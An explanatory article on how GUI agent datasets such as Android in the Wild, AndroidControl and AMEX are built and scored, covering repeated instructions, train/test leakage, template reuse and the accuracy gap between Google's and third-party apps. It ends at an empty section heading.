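# How GUI agent datasets differ from real-world tasks: repeated instructions, few apps and simple requests

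## What GUI agent datasets contain and how agents are scored

A GUI agent is an AI system that carries out requests by tapping, clicking, scrolling and typing in a graphical user interface (GUI), the screen of buttons, menus and text fields on a phone or computer. Most current agents use a large language model, often one that also takes images as input, to choose each action. Earlier automation of this kind ran on scripts. *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) describes these scripts as effective for fixed workflows but in need of manual updates whenever a layout or task changed. Other assistants use application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program call another directly, but they can do only what each app's maker has chosen to expose. A GUI agent doesn't need an API because it uses the interface the app provides for people.

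Developers train GUI agents on datasets of recorded tasks and test them on held-out parts of the same datasets or on separate benchmarks. Many of the datasets repeat a small set of instructions, concentrate on a few apps, or contain short, fully specified requests. A high score on such a dataset may be a poor predictor of how often the agent will do what people ask in everyday use.

### One request, from instruction to completion

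*Mapping Natural Language Instructions to Mobile UI Action Sequences* (Li, He and colleagues, 2020) introduced PixelHelp, a small dataset built from Google's help pages for its Pixel Android phones. One request in the dataset is "turn on Wi-Fi", for which the help page lists four actions: open the Settings app, tap "Network & internet", tap "Wi-Fi", and turn on the switch.

An agent starts with the instruction (the request in ordinary language) and the current screen. It receives the screen as a screenshot, a text list of the elements on display, or both. The list usually comes from the accessibility tree, a description of the screen that the operating system provides for assistive software, and it gives each element's label, position and state, such as whether a switch is on. The agent then outputs a single action, such as a tap at the coordinates of the Settings icon. After the phone executes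 the tap, the agent receives the new screen and a history of its earlier actions, and outputs the next action.

After four rounds Wi-Fi is on, but the agent must still end the task with a special action that declares it complete. Another action declares a task impossible. "Turn on Wi-Fi" therefore takes five steps, including the final declaration.

### Recorded episodes and live devices

An episode is one recorded attempt at one instruction. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) presents AndroidControl, a dataset with typical episodes. Each contains the instruction, a screenshot and an accessibility tree for every screen, and the list of actions between screens. An episode with four actions therefore has five screenshots. Each action is one of eight types (click, long press, type text, scroll, go home, go back, open an app, wait) plus details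 such as the touch coordinates or the typed text.

People produce these recordings. For AndroidControl, 20 annotators operated physical phones through a web page over the course of a year. Each wrote the overall instruction first and then, before every action, typed a short description such as "set the hours to 6". The dataset keeps both, as high-level and low-level instructions respectively. For *Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023), raters instead received an instruction and carried it out with a mouse and keyboard on an emulator, a software imitation of a phone.

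A static dataset is a collection of such episodes, with no live device for the agent to operate. To test an agent, the evaluation software supplies the instruction, one recorded screen and the actions that the human took before it. The agent predicts the next action, and the software compares the prediction with the recorded one, then moves to the next recorded screen whatever the agent predicted. A wrong tap therefore doesn't affect later steps, and the agent has no chance to notice the mistake and repair it. A sensible route that differs from the human's gets no credit unless the matching rules happen to accept it. Static datasets are attractive because nobody has to keep hundreds of apps installed, logged in and working.

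An interactive benchmark runs a real or emulated device and checks the outcome. In *AndroidWorld*, by Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2025), the agent operates an emulated phone with 20 apps. If the task is to send a text message, a script checks the phone's message database for the right text to the right number, regardless of the steps the agent took. Each of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks is an instruction template with slots for things like names, dates and file contents, which the software fills at random before every run. The software also resets the apps and sets the clock to the same moment in October 2023, so that "next Tuesday" always means the same day.

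*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does the equivalent for a desktop computer running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Its software restores a virtual machine to a saved state, opens files and windows to imitate work in progress, and lets the agent control the mouse and keyboard. A script then checks the result, such as whether the finished spreadsheet is correct or whether Amazon's cookies are gone from the browser. Writing these checks is slow. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours on OSWorld's 369 tasks, which partly explains why interactive benchmarks have hundreds of tasks while static datasets have thousands.

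OSWorld and AndroidWorld also limit the number of actions an agent can take. OSWorld's original experiments stopped the agent after 15 steps, and AndroidWorld typically allows twice as many steps as a human annotator needed for the task.

### Step accuracy and success rate

Suppose an agent attempts the Wi-Fi task on a static dataset. On the third screen, it taps "Airplane mode" where the human tapped "Wi-Fi", but its other four predictions match. Its step accuracy, the share of actions that match the recorded action or an accepted equivalent, is 4/5, or 80%.

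*A Dataset for Interactive Vision-Language Navigation with Unknown Command Feasibility* (Burns, Arsan and colleagues, 2022) reports a stricter measure, the complete-sequence score. It is 1 if the predicted sequence has the same length as the recorded one and matches it at every step, and 0 otherwise. The agent's same five predictions score 0.

Success rate is the share of whole tasks completed, and on a live phone the only thing that matters is whether Wi-Fi ends up on. Perhaps the agent notices that it has switched on airplane mode, switches it off again, and finishes two steps late. That is a success. Or it carries on tapping where it expects the Wi-Fi switch to be, and fails. The static score of 80% is the same in either case. (Success is not always all or nothing. AndroidWorld has a task that asks the agent to turn on Wi-Fi and open a named app, and it gives half a point for each part.)

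A rough conversion exists between the two measures. If every step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and no mistake can be repaired, then an agent completes a five-step task with probability p⁵:

| Step accuracy | Chance of completing five steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |

Li and colleagues use this calculation for AndroidControl to show that finishing a five-step task 95% of the time requires 99% step accuracy. The assumptions are crude. Real agents can sometimes recover from errors, and their errors probably cluster in particular tasks, so several errors may spoil only one episode. Both effects make the true completion rate higher than the calculation suggests. Still, a reader who sees "90%" in a paper needs to know whether it measures steps or whole tasks before concluding that the agent completes nine tasks in ten.

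Step accuracy can be calculated in two ways. One pools all the steps in the test set, and the other scores each episode and averages those scores. Suppose an agent gets both steps right in a two-step episode and four of eight right in a longer one. Its pooled accuracy is 6 out of 10, or 60%, but its average by episode is 75%, because the short episode counts as much as the long one. Rawles and colleagues base their Android in the Wild results on per-episode scores, while AndroidControl's results are based on individual steps.

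### The main datasets

MoTIF, Burns and colleagues' dataset, is distinctive because some of its requests are impossible in the app they are given for. *AMEX* (Chai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) contains longer tasks in popular apps and descriptions of what the elements on each screen do.

| Dataset | Year | Platform | Episodes | Unique instructions | Apps or websites | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
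| PixelHelp | 2020 | Android, static | 187 | 187 | 4 | 4.2 |
| MoTIF | 2021 | Android, static | 4,707 | 276 (other counts: 480; 6,100) | 125 | 4.5 |
| Android in the Wild | 2023 | Android, static | 715,142 | 30,378 | 357+ | 6.5 |
| AndroidControl | 2024 | Android, static | 15,283 | 14,548 | 833 | 5.5 |
| AMEX | 2024 | Android, static | not stated separately | 3,046 | 192 | 12.8 |
| AndroidWorld | 2025 | Android, interactive | live runs | 116 templates | 20 | varies by task |
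| OSWorld | 2024 | Ubuntu desktop, interactive | live runs | 369 tasks | 8 main apps, plus system apps | varies by task |

These numbers are less certain than they look in a table, and MoTIF's is the worst case. Crowdworkers wrote about 6,100 commands for it, but *Mobile App Tasks with Iterative Feedback (MoTIF)* (Burns, Arsan and colleagues, 2021) had demonstrations for only 480 pairs of a command and an app. The papers on Android in the Wild and AndroidControl both give 276 unique instructions, presumably because one command was often used for several apps. Later papers variously give 6,100, 480 or 276 as the size of MoTIF, but 276 is the relevant figure for training an agent on demonstrations.

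Reported step counts also vary for the same dataset. AndroidControl averages 5.5 steps per task as recorded. Before training, its creators merge each typing action with the tap that selects the text field, add a closing declaration, and drop some steps whose target is missing from the accessibility tree, which brings the training set's average to 5.2. Chai and colleagues list the dataset's average as 4.8. The "357+" figure for Android in the Wild combines 159 apps with at least 198 websites, so it is not directly comparable to AndroidControl's 833 apps.

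### Two sources of error in a score

The gap between a reported score and performance in ordinary use has two parts, and a little algebra separates them. Divide all tasks into types, and for each type t write:

- s(t) for the agent's true success rate on that type
- m(t) for the success rate that the benchmark measures on it
- p_b(t) for the type's share of the benchmark
- p_u(t) for its share of real use

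The reported score is Σ p_b(t) m(t), and the score a user would experience is Σ p_u(t) s(t). Subtract one from the other, then add and subtract Σ p_b(t) s(t), and the difference becomes:

reported score − real-use score = Σ p_b(t) [m(t) − s(t)] + Σ [p_b(t) − p_u(t)] s(t)

The first part is mismeasurement, where the agent's success is measured incorrectly even on the benchmark's own types of task. This happens when test instructions have leaked into the training data, when the scoring rules reject valid actions or accept bad ones, or when the recorded "correct" action is wrong. Treating step accuracy as task success is also mismeasurement. Under the assumptions above, an agent with 90% step accuracy completes only 59% of five-step tasks, so this error alone overstates its success by 31 percentage points.

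The task mix can also make the total score misleading, even when every measurement is perfect, because the benchmark may contain types of task in different proportions from real use. In an invented example, an agent succeeds on 80% of familiar tasks and 50% of unfamiliar ones. On a benchmark of 90% familiar and 10% unfamiliar tasks, it scores 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%. For a user whose requests are 30% familiar and 70% unfamiliar, the same agent scores 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 50% = 59%, which is 18 points lower.

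Either sum can be negative, and the dataset then understates how well the agent does in real use. A strict matching rule that marks good alternative actions as errors pushes m(t) below s(t). A benchmark can also over-represent hard tasks. Rawles and colleagues found that the open-source apps in AndroidWorld often pose harder problems than popular apps, which tend to offer more shortcuts. If ordinary users spend most of their time in popular apps, AndroidWorld's task mix may well lower the agent's score. The two errors can also cancel, so a benchmark might come close to the real-use figure by luck.

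The split between the mismeasurement and task-mix sums depends on how finely the tasks are divided, but their total does not. If "changing a phone setting" is a single task type, a benchmark that happens to include only the easy settings mismeasures that type. If easy and hard settings are separate types, the same fault counts toward the task-mix sum instead.

These datasets were built without data on p_u(t), so their tasks come from other sources. PixelHelp's tasks come from help pages. MoTIF's come from crowdworkers who explored an app and then wrote requests for it, and AndroidControl's come from annotators who turned feature descriptions written by a language model into tasks. OSWorld's come largely from tutorials and forum questions, with popularity judged by views and votes. This is closer to real demand but still not a sample of what people ask an agent to do. Android in the Wild contains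 no interactions from real users.

Not knowing p_u(t) matters less if an agent performs about equally well on all types of task. With two types, the task-mix error is the difference in one type's share between the dataset and real use, multiplied by the difference in the agent's success rates on the two types. In the example above, that is 60 points times 30 points, or 18 points. With any number of types, the error cannot exceed the gap between the agent's highest and lowest success rates. Researchers can estimate that gap without data on real use by testing one agent on familiar and unfamiliar instructions, apps and kinds of request.

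## Repeated instructions and the split between training and test data

Android in the Wild has 715,142 episodes but only 30,378 distinct instructions, an average of about 24 episodes per instruction. Hardly any instruction is near that average. The subset for Google's apps has about 2,000 episodes per instruction, while the typical shopping instruction has one or two. This repetition narrows the range of requests an agent learns from. If researchers split the episodes at random, it also puts the same instructions in both the training and test data, so an agent may score well only because it was trained on the same requests.

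### Where the repetition is

Android in the Wild has five subsets, and Rawles and colleagues give the totals for each:

| Subset | Tasks | Episodes | Share of episodes | Instructions | Episodes per instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleApps | Gmail, Photos, Settings and other Google apps | 625,542 | 87.5% | 306 | 2,044 |
| Install | Installing apps and logging in | 25,760 | 3.6% | 688 | 37 |
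| WebShopping | Shopping websites | 28,061 | 3.9% | 13,473 | 2.1 |
| General | Questions and assorted app and web tasks | 9,476 | 1.3% | 545 | 17 |
| Single | Single steps, mostly from web shopping | 26,303 | 3.7% | 15,366 | 1.7 |
| Total | | 715,142 | 100% | 30,378 | 24 |

GoogleApps contains seven of every eight episodes but 1% of the distinct instructions. Another 95% of the instructions are in WebShopping and Single, which together contain less than 8% of the episodes.

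The collection method probably explains much of this. For the four multi-step subsets, the researchers drew up instructions and assigned them to raters at random, so a short list produced many recordings of each instruction. Shopping instructions are easy to multiply because a pattern like "add {item} to the cart on {shop}" yields a new instruction for every product and website. For Single, raters watched finished recordings and labelled at least three short stretches in each in their own words, so most of the labels were new sentences.

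The count of 30,378 is therefore a poor guide to variety. A better one is the effective number of instructions, a measure that ecologists apply to species and call the inverse Simpson index. The chance that two randomly chosen episodes record the same instruction is Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of episodes that record instruction i. The effective number is one divided by that chance. It is the number of equally common instructions that would give the same chance of a match.

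The published totals stop at the subset, so the calculation has to assume that repetition is even within each one. A subset with share q of the episodes and n instructions then adds q²/n to the sum:

- GoogleApps adds 0.8747² / 306 = 0.0025004
- The other four subsets together add 0.0000024

The sum is 0.0025028, and its reciprocal is about 400. By this measure, Android in the Wild is as varied as a dataset of about 400 equally common instructions. Rawles and colleagues don't report this figure, which is calculated from the subset totals. It is an upper bound, because a match is more likely if some instructions in a subset are more common than others. It also overstates variety by treating two shopping requests as entirely different if they name different products. Dropping GoogleApps would remove 87% of the episodes and raise the effective number of instructions to about 6,500.

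GoogleApps does not dominate the published scores, because Rawles and colleagues score each of the five subsets separately and then average the results. With each subset weighted at one fifth, the same formula gives an effective number of about 3,700 instructions. This weighting improves the test but does not change the training data. An agent trained on the full dataset still gets seven of every eight examples from 306 instructions, unless its developers reweight the subsets.

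Even 2,000 recordings of one instruction differ from one another. The raters used four versions of Android and eight types of device, and each episode began from a random screen, so they had to find their own way to the right app. An agent may learn from this variation how to reach the Wi-Fi switch from almost anywhere. But it learns nothing about requests outside the 306, and the two-thousandth recording of a request surely adds less than a recording of a new request would have.

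### The criticism from later datasets

Chai and colleagues, who built AMEX, criticize Android in the Wild for having few instructions that involve third-party apps (those made by companies other than Google). Most of the activity is in Chrome and other system apps. They also say that repeated instructions make much of the data redundant, and the subset totals support this.

Their comparison of datasets lists 1,539 unique instructions "on general third-party apps" for Android in the Wild, against 3,046 for AMEX. The 1,539 is almost certainly the sum of the GoogleApps, Install and General subsets (306 + 688 + 545). That sum leaves out the shopping and single-step instructions but includes 306 instructions for Google's own apps, which are not third-party.

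Li and colleagues kept only the episodes that involve Android apps and found a similar total, about 1,600 unique instructions in 505,000 episodes across 167 apps. The two selections can't be identical, because GoogleApps alone has more than 505,000 episodes. Still, both suggest that without web shopping, the largest phone dataset averages at least 300 episodes per distinct request.

Other entries in the AMEX comparison follow different counting rules. The comparison lists 15,283 unique instructions for AndroidControl, but that is the number of episodes, and the dataset has 14,548 unique instructions. It lists 2,504 for Android in the Zoo and 1,539 for Android in the Wild, although the first dataset is a selection from the second and can't contain more distinct instructions. Presumably the 2,504 includes shopping requests and the 1,539 does not. Which count to use depends on whether asking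 for a different pair of headphones makes a new task. Android in the Wild has ten times as many instructions as AMEX if every distinct wording counts, but half as many by Chai and colleagues' count.

Android in the Zoo (2024) addresses the repetition most directly. *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a sample from Android in the Wild meant to reduce redundancy and filter out faulty recordings. The sample keeps about 2,500 episodes, roughly one in 286, and each has its own instruction. It also adds written descriptions of the screens and of what each action achieved.

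However, Android in the Zoo is much smaller than the full dataset, with about 18,600 screens against 5.7 million. Its fixed split has 1,998 training and 506 test episodes, and the two parts differ more than they would if the episodes had been divided at random. Test episodes average 9.3 screens and training episodes 7.0, calculated from the totals in *MAGNET* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The test set may therefore be hard for reasons unrelated to new instructions.

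AndroidControl avoided the problem during data collection. It has 14,548 instructions in 15,283 episodes, so at most about a tenth of its episodes can share an instruction with another episode. Mind2Web, a dataset of tasks on 137 websites, has one demonstration for each of its 2,350 instructions. Like Android in the Wild, MoTIF repeats exact wordings heavily, with about 17 demonstrations for each of its 276 instructions.

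### How a random split leaks

The standard test for Android in the Wild splits the data by episode, or individual recording. Rawles and colleagues shuffled the episodes within each subset and put 80% into training, 10% into validation (for choosing settings) and 10% into the test. No episode appears twice, but the same instruction can appear in all three parts.

Take a test episode whose instruction has k other recordings. Each of those has an 80% chance of landing in the training set and a 20% chance of landing elsewhere. The chance that none of them is in training is therefore about 0.2^k:

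| Other recordings of the instruction (k) | Chance that none is in training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.00001% |

A typical GoogleApps instruction has about 1,635 recordings in the training set, so the GoogleApps test set is very unlikely to contain an unseen instruction. Install and General average 37 and 17 recordings per instruction, so their overlap between training and test data is almost as complete if the repetition is roughly even. The overlap is smaller for WebShopping and Single. At most 82% of WebShopping test episodes, and about two thirds of those in Single, share an instruction with a training episode.

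The leak is particularly useful to an agent on a static dataset, where it never leaves a path that a person took. In the training data, many people took nearly the same path for a GoogleApps task. A simple program that found the most similar training screen for the same instruction and copied the action might do quite well without being able to work out an unfamiliar request.

An instruction-wise split puts all recordings of the same instruction in the same set, so that models aren't tested on instructions from their training data. Researchers can also split the data by instruction template, which keeps requests with the same sentence pattern together.

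### How much the leak is worth

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *SeeClick*, argued that the original split carries a clear risk of overfitting, meaning that agents learn the particular examples at the expense of skills that transfer. They chose 2,939 instructions, kept one recording of each, and trained on 80% of them. Their agent, also called SeeClick, works from screenshots alone. They tested it on both splits:

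| Subset | Original split | Instruction-wise split | Drop in points | Training episodes, original | Training episodes, instruction-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleApps | 75.9% | 54.9% | 21.0 | 500,000 | 245 |
| Install | 79.6% | 66.4% | 13.2 | 20,600 | 550 |
| WebShopping | 73.1% | 57.6% | 15.5 | 22,400 | 560 |
| General | 67.6% | 54.0% | 13.6 | 7,600 | 436 |
| Single | 84.6% | 63.5% | 21.1 | 21,000 | 560 |
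| Average score, total episodes | 76.2% | 59.3% | 16.9 | 572,000 | 2,351 |

The scores are step accuracy, and the training sizes are 80% of each subset or selection. The 17-point drop can't be attributed to the leak alone, because the available training data also shrank by a factor of more than 200. An agent with so much less to learn from would probably do worse even on familiar requests.

Leakage also explains the differences between subsets poorly. GoogleApps and Single both lose 21 points, but if leakage caused the whole drop, GoogleApps should lose the most and Single the least, because instructions in Single average fewer than two recordings. Install loses only 13 points despite almost complete leakage. Both causes probably contribute, and this comparison can't separate them.

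The original split also barely distinguishes one agent from another. Cheng and colleagues report scores of 74.3% for Auto-UI, 76.2% for SeeClick and 76.9% for CogAgent, which has nearly twice as many parameters as SeeClick. They attribute the similar scores to overfitting and doubt that better designs or larger models would raise them much. Faulty labels could also limit scores.

Rawles and colleagues had already run a comparison that kept the training set large. They used a language model to turn every instruction into two kinds of template. A subject template masks the things the request names, so "add jbl flip 4 to the cart on bestbuy" becomes "add {subject1} to the cart on {subject2}". A verb template masks the action, so "open the shopping cart" and "view the shopping cart" share a template. They assigned 80% of the templates to training and kept 10% for the test. In further tests, they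 held out the newest version of Android, or whole apps and websites, which they call domains.

Their best agent, BC-history, learned by behavioural cloning, or imitation of the recorded actions, and receives the two previous steps along with the current screen. Its step accuracy was:

| Test | GoogleApps | Install | WebShopping | General | Single | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard split | 75.7% | 77.5% | 68.5% | 63.7% | 80.3% | 73.1% |
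| New subject templates | 48.4% | 76.4% | 69.5% | 65.4% | 82.8% | 68.5% |
| New verb templates | 57.4% | 77.7% | 68.4% | 64.1% | 84.6% | 70.4% |
| New Android version | 63.4% | 66.5% | 56.7% | 52.5% | 77.0% | 63.2% |
| New domains | none | 66.9% | 49.6% | none | 62.6% | 59.7% |

The average score falls by 4.6 points on new subject templates and by 2.7 on new verb templates. All of that loss comes from GoogleApps, where the score falls by 27 and 18 points respectively. The other four subsets rise by about one point on average in both tests. These averages weight all five subsets equally. If each subset counted in proportion to its episodes, the average would fall much further on new subject templates, from about 75% to 52%.

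Rawles and colleagues give two reasons for the GoogleApps result. The GoogleApps tasks are rather distinct from one another, which makes unfamiliar ones hard, and each prompt has many demonstrations, which makes the standard test easier.

The results on Install suggest that how distinct the tasks are matters more than how often instructions repeat. In its standard split, too, almost all test instructions also appear in the training data, yet new templates lower the agent's score by only about a point or not at all. Install requests are so similar that an agent that has learned to install and log in to 70 apps has most of what it needs for the next one. In GoogleApps, holding out a template may remove the only training examples of that task.

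The template tests may understate how much performance drops on truly new requests. The language model produced 22,122 verb templates from 30,378 instructions, so most templates contain a single instruction, and a "new" template can be a light rewording of one in the training set.

The GoogleApps test also uses very few tasks. Its 306 instructions can form at most 306 templates, and a tenth of those, or about 30, would be in the test set. Rawles and colleagues put the uncertainty of BC-history's scores below 0.1%, which is justified only if thousands of recordings of the same few tasks count as independent evidence. If the agent's accuracy varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points (an invented but plausible figure), the average over 30 tasks would have a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, however many times people recorded each task. The 27- and 18-point drops are too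 large to dismiss because of this margin, but their exact sizes are unreliable.

PaLM 2's scores help show whether the held-out tests are harder in themselves. Rawles and colleagues tested this general language model without training it on the dataset or giving it any examples, so leakage between the training and test data couldn't have raised its scores. It scored 30.9% on the standard test, 33.7% on new subject templates and 32.6% on new verb templates. Each test had only 288 episodes, so the margins of error are around 5 points, but the scores give no sign that the template tests are harder. PaLM 2 scored 25.3% on new domains, so those episodes may well be harder for any agent.

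The domain average covers only three subsets, and the paper is inconsistent about which three. The description of the split excludes GoogleApps and Single, while the breakdown of results has no domain scores for GoogleApps and General. If the breakdown is right, the standard score for the same three subsets is 75.4%, and the score drops by 15.7 points on new domains. If the description is right, the standard score is 69.9% and the drop is 10.2 points. Either drop is larger than the average effect of new templates.

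The leak between training and test data raises scores by only a few points in an equally weighted average, but perhaps by 20 or more for the distinct tasks in GoogleApps. Whether those points are an error depends on what people ask for. Real users repeat themselves, and an agent that has seen 1,600 demonstrations of "turn wifi off" will do it well when asked. The standard split is a reasonably fair measure of performance on familiar requests, but its score is misleading as a forecast for all requests. Based on BC-history's GoogleApps scores, each 10% of a user's requests that follow a new subject template would lower the agent's step accuracy by about 2.7 points.

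### Templates behind unique instructions

Removing repeated instructions doesn't remove tasks that repeat in different words. Sun and colleagues point out that the instructions in two newer datasets, GUI-Odyssey and AMEX, follow templates despite their varied wording. GUI-Odyssey is a phone dataset of tasks that often span several apps. Its creators generated the tasks from templates and then rephrased them in natural language. AMEX's creators don't describe their instructions as following templates.

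Chai and colleagues' description of their method supports this. For each app, annotators wrote 5 to 10 complex instructions. A GPT model expanded these into 80 to 100 with similar structure and intent, and people then corrected or removed the impractical ones. One original instruction was for a stay in Washington DC from 11 to 15 June on Booking.com. The model turned it into a stay in New York from 3 to 7 May. Annotators had to change this version because those dates were no longer available.

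Sun and colleagues found 58 apps among the AMEX instructions, or about 52 instructions per app and perhaps 5 to 10 per seed. The leakage formula also applies to instructions that share a seed. If an instruction has four relatives from the same seed, and a random split puts 80% of instructions into training, the chance that none of the relatives is in the training set is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Almost every test task can therefore have a close relative in the training data, even if no instruction appears in both sets.

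For GUI-Odyssey, Sun and colleagues therefore held out 20% of the templates to test the agent on new ones. They split the instructions from the remaining templates into 75% source data, which the agent learns from, and 25% for an in-distribution test. They then cut the in-distribution test to 309 episodes and the new-template test to 311. They re-split AMEX by app and by type of app, but not by template. Its in-distribution test is a random fifth of the instructions for each familiar app, so instructions from the same template can still appear in both the source data and the test.

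The GUI agent MAGNET is a good test of how much templates help, because it has a memory of past workflows. It groups similar instructions and turns each group into a general procedure, such as searching for an app and installing it, with a placeholder for the app's name. A second memory stores pictures of buttons and icons with descriptions of what they do. Without any memory, the version built on the Qwen2.5-VL-32B model had a step accuracy of 48.1% on the in-distribution GUI-Odyssey test and 59.7% on the in-distribution AMEX test. Workflow memory alone raised these to 49.7% and 62.3%, and both memories together raised them to 50.2% and 62.8%.

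On new templates and new apps, the workflow memory slightly lowered the same agent's accuracy, as one would expect if its value came from meeting the same templates again. But it gave moderate gains on entirely new types of app, the least familiar test, and a version built on Gemini 2.5 Pro gained from both memories under most conditions. The effects are small throughout, and the tests differ in episode length as well as familiarity. AMEX episodes average 16.5 screens for new apps and 9.5 for new types of app. There is strong evidence that templates exist, but still little evidence of how much they inflate scores.

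### Fresh parameters

Interactive benchmarks such as AndroidWorld often use templates openly. Each run fills the template with new values, so an agent can't succeed by replaying recorded taps. The right contact may be in a different place and the text to type will differ, so the agent has to read the request and find the matching items on the screen. Random values also show whether success on a task depends on which name or date was chosen.

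However, new values don't change the kind of task, the app or the sentence pattern. Saving a contact takes the same steps for every name. AndroidWorld can produce an enormous number of instructions, but its variety of tasks is better measured by its 116 templates. When each template counts once in the score, the effective number of templates is also 116, because none dominates the way GoogleApps does.

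Practice on the test's own templates can therefore raise a score even if every value is new. Sun and colleagues ran such an experiment with MAGNET on the 61 tasks that AndroidWorld classes as easy. MAGNET started with memories from AMEX and completed 19 of the tasks (31.1%). It then went through all 61 repeatedly, storing what it learned each time, and after three rounds it completed 25 (41.0%). By then, only 26% of the workflows it retrieved came from AMEX.

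Sun and colleagues present this as adaptation to a new environment, which is a fair description for an assistant that serves one person with regular habits. But the resulting score is not comparable with that of an agent that meets the tasks for the first time. Small differences in score also deserve caution. In their main comparison, where agents could practise beforehand, MAGNET scored 42.6% and a rival called Agent-S scored 41.0%, a difference of one task.

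MiniWoB, an older web example, has about 100 simplified browser tasks that random seeds can turn into billions of variants. Cheng and colleagues trained SeeClick on 50 successful episodes for each task and tested it with 50 random seeds per task. It completed 71% of the runs across 55 tasks. The score measures how well the agent handles new variants of tasks it was trained on, and an entirely new browser task could be much harder.

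### The splits in recent papers

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use different versions of Android in the Wild. *Less is More* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists 2,939 tasks, the same number as in Cheng and colleagues' selection, and compares its results with SeeClick's 59.3%, so it appears to use the instruction-wise split. Its agent, SimpAgent, reaches 71.3%. Qwen2-VL-2B, the model SimpAgent is built on, has about a fifth as many parameters as SeeClick and reaches 69.0% after ordinary training on the same data.

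SimpAgent's score on unseen instructions is within 5 points of SeeClick's score on the leaky split, even though the instruction-wise split still has only about 2,350 training episodes. Much of the difficulty in 2024, including SeeClick's 17-point drop, may have arisen because models needed more examples than the new split provided.

The May 2025 version of the AMEX paper criticizes the repeated instructions but appears to use the original test set. Chai and colleagues report 76.3% for an agent trained only on Android in the Wild, and 78.7% after adding AMEX to the training data. These scores don't show that the agent is better than SimpAgent, because SimpAgent was tested on new instructions and this agent mostly on familiar ones.

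Berkovitch et al. and Sun et al. both use Android in the Zoo with its ready-made split. These papers are too few to establish which practice is most common, but they are enough to make the phrase "accuracy on Android in the Wild" ambiguous.

Even an instruction-wise split prevents only leakage from its own training set. Cheng and colleagues' test instructions also appear in the wider dataset, which has been public since 2023. If a model's developers used those episodes in earlier training, the model would have been trained on the test instructions before anyone made the split.

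## Narrow app coverage and the gap between Google's apps and others

A dataset can have a different instruction in every episode and still cover only a few apps. An agent trained on it sees few interfaces, and testing it on the same apps doesn't measure how well it works in others. Accuracy can vary greatly between apps. In AndroidControl, the best agent got 82.5% of steps right in Google's own apps and 58.7% in apps from other companies.

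### Why the number of apps misleads

Papers usually describe coverage with a count of apps, which doesn't show how unevenly the episodes are distributed among them. If a dataset has 100 apps, but 90% of its episodes are in one app and the rest are spread evenly over the other 99, its effective number of apps is only 1.2 by the inverse Simpson index. Android in the Wild is also uneven, since most of its episodes are in its GoogleApps subset.

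The number of apps in a dataset also doesn't show which apps it covers. Popular apps tend to have cleaner interfaces, and their makers are more likely to label every element for assistive software. In a less carefully built app, an icon may appear in the accessibility tree as an unlabeled button. Li and colleagues gave their AndroidControl agent a text list made from this tree and left out most unlabeled elements, so such an icon may have been missing from the agent's input.

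Annotators for AndroidControl could use any app they liked, so the dataset covers 833 apps, from Gmail and Amazon to small regional ones. Li and colleagues wanted that range because they suspected that popular apps are easier for agents. To check, they compared results on Google's apps with results on third-party apps.

### The gap in AndroidControl

The comparison uses a random sample of 500 steps from the test set. The percentages imply that about 103 were in Google's apps and 397 in third-party apps, although the paper doesn't give the counts. Each agent took the test twice, once with only the overall request, such as adding an alarm for Saturday mornings at 6, and once with the annotator's description of the next step as well.

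| Agent | Request only: Google | Request only: third-party | Gap | Step spelled out: Google | Step spelled out: third-party | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2S, untrained | 30.1% | 18.9% | 11.2 | 41.5% | 39.6% | 1.9 |
| PaLM 2L, untrained | 39.8% | 34.0% | 5.8 | 46.2% | 42.1% | 4.1 |
| GPT-4, untrained | 45.6% | 28.7% | 16.9 | 54.7% | 46.6% | 8.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, untrained | 39.8% | 24.4% | 15.4 | 52.8% | 42.9% | 9.9 |
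| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 5 examples in the prompt | 52.0% | 38.5% | 13.5 | 37.7% | 52.0% | −14.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 10 examples | 47.6% | 38.3% | 9.3 | 38.7% | 54.1% | −15.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 100 examples | 45.6% | 37.9% | 7.7 | 49.1% | 54.5% | −5.4 |
| PaLM 2S, trained on 5 episodes | 38.8% | 26.2% | 12.6 | 57.5% | 56.3% | 1.2 |
| PaLM 2S, 10 episodes | 36.9% | 28.0% | 8.9 | 58.5% | 57.6% | 0.9 |
| PaLM 2S, 100 episodes | 48.5% | 35.8% | 12.7 | 59.4% | 61.9% | −2.5 |
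| PaLM 2S, 1,000 episodes | 66.0% | 49.6% | 16.4 | 72.6% | 69.0% | 3.6 |
| PaLM 2S, 10,000 episodes | 74.8% | 54.7% | 20.1 | 79.2% | 77.9% | 1.3 |
| PaLM 2S, all 13,604 episodes | 82.5% | 58.7% | 23.8 | 86.8% | 85.0% | 1.8 |

"Untrained" here means not trained on AndroidControl. When given only the request, every agent does better in Google's apps than in others. The sample is small, so the gaps are rough estimates. The best agent's gap is 24 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, and GPT-4's is 17, with a margin of about 11. PaLM 2L's gap of 6 points could be due to chance.

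When given an instruction for each step, the best agent does almost as well in third-party apps as in Google's. It can find and operate the right element in both, but it's much worse at working out what to do next in third-party apps. Without those instructions, it would complete 38% of five-step requests in Google's apps and 7% in the others, using the crude conversion from steps to tasks.

When the best agent is given only the request, its overall accuracy also depends on the mix of apps. If four fifths of the steps are in Google's apps, its accuracy is 0.8 × 82.5% + 0.2 × 58.7% = 77.7%. If only one fifth are, the same agent's accuracy is 63.5%, a 14-point difference due entirely to the task mix. AndroidControl's own sample is close to the second mix, and the agent scores 63.6% on it. When every step is spelled out, the same change of mix changes the score by about one point. Both mixes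 are illustrations, but a dataset as heavy in Google's apps as Android in the Wild is closer to the first.

### Possible causes of the gap

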